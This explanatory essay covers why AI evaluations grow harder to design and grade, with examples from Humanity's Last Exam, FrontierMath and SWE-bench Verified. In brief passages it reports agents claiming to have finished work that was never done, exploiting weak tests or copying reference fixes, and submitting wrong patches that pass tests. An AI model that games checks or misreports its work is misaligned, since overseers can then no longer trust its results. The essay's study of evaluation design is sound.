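# Why AI evaluations become harder to design and grade as tasks grow more complex

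## What an evaluation consists of, and what complexity changes

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Someone sets the system a task, the system produces an answer or a piece of work, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model. A fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to catch faults before a release. Researchers and governments use them to track how fast AI is advancing and to get early warning of dangerous abilities.

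For years, a typical test item was small, such as a photograph to label or a multiple-choice question with a known answer. Many current systems are agents, AI models that act over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser, so the test tasks have grown too. An agent may have to build the core of an operating system from its source code, or do work that would take a skilled person days. In the title of a 2026 update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is expense. The rest comes from the logic of testing and appears even in a task small enough to describe in a paragraph.

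### The parts of a small task

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a login page that lets visitors in when they leave the password field empty. An evaluation built around this bug has five parts. The instructions describe the bug and how the repaired program must behave. The environment is a copy of the program's code inside a container (a sealed-off system with its own files and software), together with the tools the agent may use. The reference solution is a repair that works. The grader, in the simplest version, is a set of small test programs that try to log in with an empty password and with no password, and check that ordinary logins still work. The score is a pass if every test passes and a fail otherwise. Anthropic's version adds other graders, including an AI model that marks the quality of the code against a rubric (a written list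 of criteria).

Each attempt at the task is a trial. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did during the trial, and the outcome is the state in which it left the environment. What the agent says in the transcript may not match the outcome. For example, it may say that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Results also vary between trials, so evaluators have to choose which measure of success to report. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

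The agent never sees the reference solution, which is used to check the grader. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with written packages of know-how, accepts a task only if its reference solution passes the grader completely. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which turns public recordings of developers' command-line sessions into tasks, checks each set of tests more thoroughly. The full reference solution has to pass every test, a run in which nothing happens has to fail every test, and a run with an incomplete solution has to fail at least one. Out of 9,492 usable recordings, the automated system rebuilt a working environment for 5,035, and 1,530 tasks passed these checks. The checks show that the tests accept one correct solution, but not that they would accept a different one that works equally well.

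### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and uses it to audit ten of them. The paper requires a sound evaluation to have both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the system gets a positive score if, and only if, it accomplished the task. An evaluation can meet either condition and fail the other.

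If the container with the login bug also holds the project's later history, including the official repair, an agent can copy the repair without understanding it. The bug is gone and the pass is correct, so outcome validity is intact, but task validity fails because the pass is not evidence of debugging skill. Task validity can also fail because a capable agent can't pass. If the program needs a software package from a server that limits requests, the agent may never get the program running, and the grader will correctly record a failure that has nothing to do with ability. Published benchmarks contain both faults. Zhu and colleagues report that request limits on one benchmark's websites kept agents from finishing their tasks. They also found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The tasks it passed ask for something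 forbidden, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing.

Even when the task is good and the environment is clean, flawed tests can grade a repair incorrectly. If the tests check an empty password but never a missing one, a half-finished repair can pass, which is a false acceptance. A false rejection occurs when the tests require a particular wording in the error message that the instructions never mentioned, and a correct repair fails because it uses different wording.

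Some faults are hard to sort this way. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one specific place. The grader rejected good work if the instructions define the task, but if the tests define it, no agent could have known what the task was. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes such a test as measuring guesswork, which seems fair under either reading, and the remedy is the same for both.

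Task validity is also the harder of the two to argue for on paper. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific visualisation, defends it partly by labelling every task with the ability it is meant to test. But a label does not rule out a shortcut or a broken tool, and to find those someone has to look at what agents actually did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly analyses transcripts for this reason. Bugs can stop an agent from solving a task it would otherwise manage, and the pass rate alone would then understate its ability.

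### Kinds of complexity

The login bug is easy to evaluate because it is simple in several ways. Discussions of harder tasks tend to describe all of these ways with a single word, such as "long" or "fuzzy". *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. At least six properties are worth distinguishing.

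Length is the easiest to measure, as the time a skilled person would need. In a longer task, an early mistake has more chances to spoil later work. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs an error completes 20 steps 67% of the time and 200 steps less than 2% of the time. (Real agents do repair errors, so their success rate falls more slowly.) For the designer, longer tasks are mostly just more expensive, because people have to produce the reference solution and be timed at the task. *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, another LessWrong essay, reports that it is becoming hard to persuade programmers to do long tasks without AI help, which leaves no unassisted human time to compare with. Grading isn't necessarily harder, since a job of a thousand steps may end in one file that is either right or wrong, but a single verdict on a week of work loses a lot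 of information. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models from a three-year span, on which partial progress was steady even where a yes-or-no judgement of usefulness would have hidden it.

Even a short task can have many acceptable solutions. Each TerminalWorld task came from a human's own session, yet the commands that agents used overlapped with that human's by a median of only 21.4%. The instructions therefore have to describe the final state without prescribing how to reach it, and the grader has to inspect that state. Test authors must also allow for solutions they haven't thought of, or the tests will reject some valid ones. Anthropic reports that during a simulated booking, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the evaluation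 counted the result as a failure.

When a task depends on an environment, the agent's input is more than text. As El Filali and Bedar point out, it includes the tools and the starting state of the system, any of which may be faulty, and a live website may change after the benchmark's release. The designer has to keep all of this fixed and reset it between trials. The grader also has to check what else the agent changed, because an agent might repair the login page but delete the customer records in the process.

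Complex tasks can also require expertise to grade. Two pages of legal advice are quick to read, but only a lawyer can say whether they are sound. Specialists must both write and grade such tasks, which limits how many there can be. Anthropic's criterion for a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. The LessWrong essay *benchmarking real work* suggests that each grading should cost around 5% of what it costs to have a person do the task. A model judge, meaning an AI model that grades answers, is cheaper, but someone still has to compare its verdicts with those of the experts it replaces.

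The same essay calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to confirm that a clear goal has been met. "Make the login page more secure" has an unclear goal. The designer can replace it with a list of requirements, but deciding what to require was part of the job, so the new version tests less. If the designer leaves the wording alone, each grader will apply their own standard, and scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the work. Many designers avoid the problem by leaving such tasks out. *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks therefore overstate what models can do in long projects, where vague goals are common. This mechanism is plausible, but the essay describes its direct evidence that models do worse on manually graded tasks as anecdotal.

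Delay is a separate problem, since it may take years to confirm that even a precise goal has been met. It takes time to learn whether a new diet improves health, for example, or whether a code change will cause trouble for the people who maintain the program next year. A designer who cannot wait has to score an early sign of success instead, or use old cases with known results, which may already be in the model's training data. Delay also affects how models are trained. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If so, models will tend to be weakest on the kinds of task that have the fewest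 tests.

These properties are separate in principle but tend to occur together in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) scored tasks for "messiness", a set of features that make real work less tidy than a test, and found that longer tasks were messier and that very few short tasks were messy. So when models fail at long tasks, length may not be the reason. *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* gives a similar example of two tasks that each take two hours, one clean and one fuzzy. If models do worse on the fuzzy one, human working time does not capture all of the difficulty. METR's data are not enough to determine how much each factor contributes, because the raters chose the messiness features partly for their expected effect on models.

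### When checking is easier than doing

A grader has to check work, and for some tasks checking is easier than doing. Solving a sudoku may take an hour of trial and error, while checking a full grid means looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and comparing the grid with the printed clues. A formal proof is similar. The mathematician writes it in a language with fixed rules of inference, and a program confirms that each step obeys them, however long the proof took to find. (A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.) *LLM verification* (2025), an essay on how much work checking takes, lists both as easy to verify. In both, the conditions for success are explicit and finite, and a grader can test them on the submitted answer without knowing how anyone arrived at it.

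For other tasks, checking has less of an advantage over solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, observes that judging a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. How easy a task is to check also depends partly on whether anyone has found a clever way to check it. Matrix multiplication has a checking shortcut, although the study gives it as an example of a task without one. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can multiply both sides of a claimed product by a random vector and compare the results, which is much faster than repeating the multiplication. Each round misses a wrong product at most half of the time, so twenty rounds miss it less than once in a million.

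Some work is harder to check than to produce. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of computer code, which may be straightforward to write but very laborious to certify as free of security flaws. A particular flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but certifying that there are none means ruling out everything an attacker might try.

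A task with many right answers can also be harder to grade than to do. As *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains, whoever does the task needs only one right answer and may pick an easy one, but the grader must be able to judge any answer submitted. Suppose the task is to produce a number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone with a computer can do this, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the task also requires the two primes, checking the answer is easy, so what the evaluator asks for matters as much as the underlying problem.

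Evaluators can also make every later grading easier by doing the hard work once, in advance. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key makes any competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests spares the grader from reading code.

These methods work poorly for research plans. No finite list of conditions defines a good plan, and there is no answer key, because many different plans could be good and the best may be one the evaluator never considered. Judging a plan largely means predicting what would happen if someone carried it out. Carrying it out takes far more resources than writing it, and one disappointing result may only mean bad luck. That leaves the opinions of experts who read the plan, so the score depends on which experts are chosen.

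### What grading errors do to a score

For tasks that do have a definite outcome, the effect of an imperfect grader is easy to calculate. Let s be the true success rate, a the false acceptance rate (the share of failed work that the grader passes) and b the false rejection rate (the share of successful work that the grader fails). Passes then come from two sources, successful work that the grader recognises and failed work that it lets through:

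observed pass rate = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use terms from medical testing, calling 1 − b the judge's sensitivity and 1 − a its specificity. Suppose a grader with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10 grades the work of a weak model and a strong one.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
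|---|---|---|
| True success rate, s | 20% | 90% |
| Successful work that passes, s(1 − b) | 18% | 81% |
| Failed work that passes, (1 − s)a | 4% | 0.5% |
| Observed pass rate | 22% | 81.5% |
| Successful work that fails, sb | 2% | 9% |

The grader raises the weak model's score by 2 percentage points and lowers the strong model's by 8.5. This happens because only successful work can be falsely rejected, and the strong model produces a lot of it, leaving little failed work for the grader to accept by mistake. Of the strong model's 18.5 points of recorded failure, 9 are grader errors. Anyone studying those failures to learn about the model's weaknesses would be looking at good work almost half of the time. For the weak model, the share is under 3%.

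With this grader, a perfect model would score 90%, and a real gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 8.5. Scores that level off near 90% might therefore reflect the grader's limit rather than the models'. The grader inflates scores when s is below a/(a + b), here one third, and deflates them when s is above it. A lenient grader raises that threshold. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it is 75%, so even a fairly capable model gets an inflated score. Solving the equation for s would correct the bias if a and b were known.

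The calculation simplifies by treating a and b as fixed properties of the grader, when they also depend on the model being graded. A stronger model may find unusual solutions that the tests wrongly reject, which raises b for that model. Similarly, a is higher for a model that has learned to exploit weak tests. Two equally capable models can therefore get different scores.

### Agreement between graders

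Lee and colleagues also assume that human graders agree, or that some procedure settles their disagreements, so that every piece of work has a true label. Without such labels, s, a and b have no clear meaning, and evaluators compare graders with each other instead. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is simple to report but can be very misleading when most verdicts are the same.

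Suppose an expert and a model judge each mark the same 100 software repairs, and each passes 90. They both pass 84, both fail 4, and disagree on the other 12, of which each passes 6. They therefore agree on 88% of the repairs. But two graders who each passed 90% of the repairs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here it equals (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. If each grader had passed only half of the repairs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

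A judge that passed every repair without reading it would agree with this expert on 90 out of 100, more than the judge that read them, but its kappa would be zero. Kappa doesn't measure correctness either, because two graders can make the same mistake. If the expert is right about every repair, it is more direct to report that the judge that read them wrongly rejects 6 of 90 good repairs and wrongly accepts 6 of 10 bad ones.

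The same arithmetic bears on whether AI models find checking easier than doing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models solve difficult mathematical problems and then check their own steps, and it compared their judgments with those of human annotators. Models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the study concludes that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a model that approved all of its own steps would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows that the models did better than approving everything, which is much weaker evidence than it would need to be to show that verifying is easier.

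## Expert questions with a single answer: errors in the answer key

A question with one short answer is the easiest kind of test item to grade, because the grader only has to compare the model's answer with the answer key and can ignore the model's reasoning. But if the key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts only an answer that repeats the question writer's mistake. Any competent teacher would notice such an error in a school exam. At the edge of a research specialty, only a few people may be able to find it, and it may take each of them a day.

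### Writing an exam that models fail

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. By then, leading models were scoring above 90% on older exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that specialists around the world wrote questions in their own fields, each with an answer and a written rationale, and competed for shares of a prize pool. The organisers tested each question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models got it wrong. Question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which went on to human review, and the final exam has 2,500 questions.

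The human reviewers did not have to check a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. This rule was practical with 13,000 candidate questions, but it meant that for many of them only the author had worked out the answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* had 3,000 questions on its first release. The organisers then ran a bug bounty, inviting the public to report faulty questions. Scale Labs also describes removing questions that models could answer by searching the web, and replacing some of them from a backup pool. This kept the exam difficult, but it also removed questions whose answers were easy to confirm, so more of the answer key depended on the question writers being right.

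In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own agent and independent specialists to compare the answers with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this synthetic element, each of which decayed within about a millisecond, and theorists expect it would be a solid. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology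 answers are wrong*).

The organisers responded with two audits of 200 questions, from which Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the exam. For biology, chemistry and health the figure is 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count against a question, which is closer to how FutureHouse worked. A lone dissenter can be mistaken, and in several cases one reviewer knew of evidence supporting the key, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The gap between 18% and 25% comes entirely from the counting rule, so the error rate of an exam like this is partly a matter of expert judgment.

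### Why filtering for failure collects wrong keys

Wrong answer keys can become common even though most of the specialists presumably wrote correct answers, because a filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps the questions whose keys are wrong.

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 candidate questions, and 50 of them have wrong answer keys. The organisers discard every question on which the models match the key. If the models can solve 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys, the organisers discard 760 of those and keep 190. They also keep all 50 questions with wrong keys, because neither the right answer nor a different wrong answer matches the key. The same 50 wrong keys now make up 21% of the remaining 240 questions, up from 5% of the original 1,000.

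In general, if w is the share of wrong keys among the candidates and p is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

share of wrong keys among the survivors = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

The table keeps w at 5% and varies p.

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
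| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 79% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 66% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% | 28% |

The exam therefore gets worse as models improve, even if the question writers are as careful as before. The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question writer, and the filter then discards the faulty question.

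In HLE's case, just under one attempt in five passed the screening against models. If every question with a wrong key passed, an initial error rate of 3% would have grown to about 16% at that stage. This is only a rough estimate, because the later review must have caught some errors and many attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question. Someone who keeps rewording a question until the models fail may also stop at a version that is ambiguous rather than difficult, and the prize money was a reason to keep trying.

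Physics questions from HLE provide direct evidence of the effect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 202 of these questions and selected the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on every attempt. Physicists who knew the relevant subfields found that the question or its reference answer was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model was wrong in only 8. Removing the 86 defective questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

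The rise needs careful interpretation because the physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed. Dropping some of those questions could hardly lower its score, and any wrong answers in the key that the model happened to match stayed in the exam. However, two models that played no part in choosing the questions also improved, Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%. The experts did review every question in CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, and found 30 defective.

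Many of these defects are omissions rather than mistakes in the physics. One problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, required an energy but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. An author who always uses the same convention may not notice that there is a choice.

Benchmark designers still filter this way. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a "hard subset" of CritPt's second version. The subset excludes the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. Any keys that are still wrong are almost certainly among the remaining 40 problems.

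### Corrected exams and current scores

Several groups have tried to repair these exams. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 HLE questions as written, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the evidence or expertise to settle them was missing. A question can need revision for its wording alone, so the share of wrong keys may be smaller than the three quarters of questions that weren't accepted as written. The scores of eight models give a better indication. They rose by 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

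The team works at Alibaba, which also develops models. It used repeated attempts by several leading models to help find suspect answer keys, and human experts made the final decisions. But a key that people revise partly based on models' answers will still tend to favor models.

Early estimates of error can be far too low. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and concluded that about 1 problem in 20 had errors that needed correction. In June 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* a revision that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier but only 5 of the other 300, which suggests that errors in the hardest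 problems are harder to fix.

Some of the corrected problems may have had the right answer and a loosely worded question. An eightfold difference is still too large to put down to definitions, and the likeliest explanation is that a second reading misses most errors. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the revision raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The flawed version was therefore adequate for choosing between two models and much less so for judging how far AI had come in mathematics. (Epoch's separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids the issue by posing problems that nobody had solved, so it has no answer key.)

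HLE's own organisers have since produced HLE-Diamond, an updated version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. They cleaned the original questions with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis's scores on the two versions are not comparable, because HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, while the older HLE results cover only text.

In early 2025, the best score on the full HLE was 8%. By the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 text-only questions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. In October, Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond without tools.

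If the organisers' estimate of 15.4% is right and the disputed keys are all wrong, a model that never made a mistake would score about 85% on the original exam. A score of 74% is therefore only about 11 points below what a perfect model would get. A score well above 85% would suggest that the disputed keys are mostly right, or that the model had learned the answer key, including its errors, most likely because it was in the training data.

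### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, built a physics test without filtering out problems that an AI could solve. They asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise in their areas, with known answers that nobody could guess or look up. The test has 50 unpublished problems. To write them, the specialists often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its conditions. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve the new version, and other experts would have needed several days.

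Answers in physics are often formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms. Ansari and colleagues found a grading program that gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A model judge could recognise the match but might make other errors. Chandra and colleagues instead supplied values for the quantities in each formula and asked for numbers, which a program can compare and which are very hard to guess. Unclear wording causes more trouble with this method. After the final runs, the team found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and it widened the key to accept the agents' choices.

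With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Without web access, Astra and Opus both solved 46. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so small differences mean little. The one problem that Astra missed with web access gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. No agent solved this problem, which its author wrote by starting from the equation but which a solver has to work out backwards from the curve.

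Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers did not match the key. The team took these answers back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers in every case. The specialists were leading researchers who had chosen their own problems, many of them variations on their own papers.

However, the correction began with answers that Astra seemed to have got wrong, so it could raise Astra's score but not lower it. If a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them. Two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong decimal by chance, but they might if they both used the same faulty formula. Some of the specialists also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes the answer key less independent of the systems it is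 used to grade.

### Solving every question again

To catch these errors, a second expert can solve each question without seeing the key. If the answers differ, the two experts compare their work or a third decides. This is a much stronger check than reading the author's rationale, because someone following a plausible derivation can easily miss a mistake in it.

Checking an answer by solving the question also takes far longer than a brief review. Reviewing each of HLE's 13,000 candidate questions once for five minutes takes about 1,100 hours, whereas solving them at two hours each would take 26,000. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. More money would only partly help, because few people have the right expertise. Ansari and colleagues had a team of several dozen physicists and could still examine only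 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges.

Checking the answer key after filtering the questions can reduce the work. In the example of 1,000 candidates, all 50 wrong keys survive the filter, so a second expert can find them by solving the 240 surviving questions instead of all 1,000. If that expert makes mistakes on 10% of the 190 sound questions, they will also disagree with 19 correct keys. Someone then has to settle 69 disagreements to find the 50 errors.

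AI models are much cheaper solvers than specialists. Astra's whole run with web access cost about $116, which is less than a specialist charges for a day. But if the model being tested also checks the key, it will miss any errors in the key that it makes itself. A model from another developer is a better choice only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM both took formulas for five dimensions from the published paper and used them unchanged in four. Human experts may also share a model's errors, because they read the same papers. On one HLE question that Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same error in three of its four attempts. It copied a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity, for which the sign was correct. A physicist who relied on that paper could make the same mistake, and the two wrong answers would then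 agree.

Suppose the second expert repeats the author's error on 15 of the 50 questions with wrong keys. Solving every question again then removes the other 35, but 15 of the 205 questions left in the exam still have wrong keys. That is 7%, compared with 5% of the original candidates. A third expert with the same training would probably repeat most of these 15 errors. A different method, such as checking a derivation on paper against a numerical simulation, is more likely to expose them, although some questions have only one known method of solution.

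## Software repairs graded by tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

A bug in a program usually has too many possible repairs for an answer key to list. A grader can instead apply a model's repair and run tests to check whether the program now works. The most widely used coding benchmarks take their bugs and tests from real software projects. Programmers wrote those tests with one particular repair in mind, and much of the trouble with these benchmarks comes from using the tests to judge other repairs.

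### How a resolved issue becomes a task

GitHub is a website where software projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it and close the issue.

In 2023, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues turned 2,294 resolved issues from 12 Python projects into a benchmark, SWE-bench. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix was merged. It must write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. It doesn't see the tests or the human programmer's patch, which serves as the reference solution.

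The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human patch, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human patch, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

This method makes it easy to collect thousands of realistic tasks, each with a solution that the maintainers approved. However, whoever wrote the fail-to-pass tests usually knew the new functions' names and the wording of the error messages, so the tests can depend on those details. This causes no problem inside the project, where only one patch has to pass. But a model's repair can be correct and still fail the tests because it uses a different name.

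### The human review of 2024

In August 2024 the best agents scored 20% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test passes only if the function warns that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing the pull request. An agent that made the setting work would fail the test.

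OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either measure. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall, which left about 540. It kept 500 of these, including as many of the longer ones as it could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

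GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also compared problems that reviewers expected to take similar amounts of time. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggests that many of the discarded problems had been unfair rather than just hard. Most of the remaining problems were still small. Reviewers estimated that fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

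The review was also better suited to finding false rejections than false acceptances. Reviewers rated how far the tests would exclude valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a comment field.

Even so, confidence in SWE-bench Verified was high. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of its 500 problems were faulty. They had examined by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading agents could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid.

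### The audit of February 2026

By the start of 2026, SWE-bench Verified scores were a standard part of model launches, but progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. On February 23, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

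The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any solver. In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of the human programmer's solution, and in 26 they checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

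If the engineers were right about these 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. The share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model had trouble with them. A problem that o3 solved every time is unlikely to have tests that reject most good solutions, but it could easily have tests that accept bad ones, which the audit was not designed to find.

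Even the minimum is well above Epoch AI's estimate from eight months earlier. OpenAI's engineers worked from a broader set of failures and had more people review each problem. As with FrontierMath, another careful reading found faults that earlier readers had missed.

One of the 82 comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. It includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give the kind of value a variable should hold. If the code said a variable was a string, the diagram should show that too. The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named get_annotation, which the new tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that function. If a patch doesn't include a function with that name, Python stops with an import error before it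 runs any test in the file, so the patch fails even if it draws every diagram correctly.

In the example from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests instead check more than the task description asks for. The function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue describes a bug in which the function omits the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The pull request that fixed this bug also fixed two other issues, and it added support for moduli that are not prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other issues.

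In the pylint case, a better test would call pyreverse and inspect the diagram. In the sympy case, the tests may be good, and the designer could fix the task by adding the two missing issues to the description or dropping the tests for them.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests taken from a pull request can also be too weak. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by having a language model write additional tests for each problem. They ran these tests on the human patch and on the patches agents had submitted to the public leaderboard. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the human patch, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand.

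One problem involves a function in the charting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The function was supposed to handle missing data. The project's test has gaps in both x and y, and an agent built by IBM passed it with a patch that removes the gaps from each list separately and reports an error if the lists then differ in length. If a value is missing only from x, the lists differ in length and the function fails, even though it was meant to handle such data.

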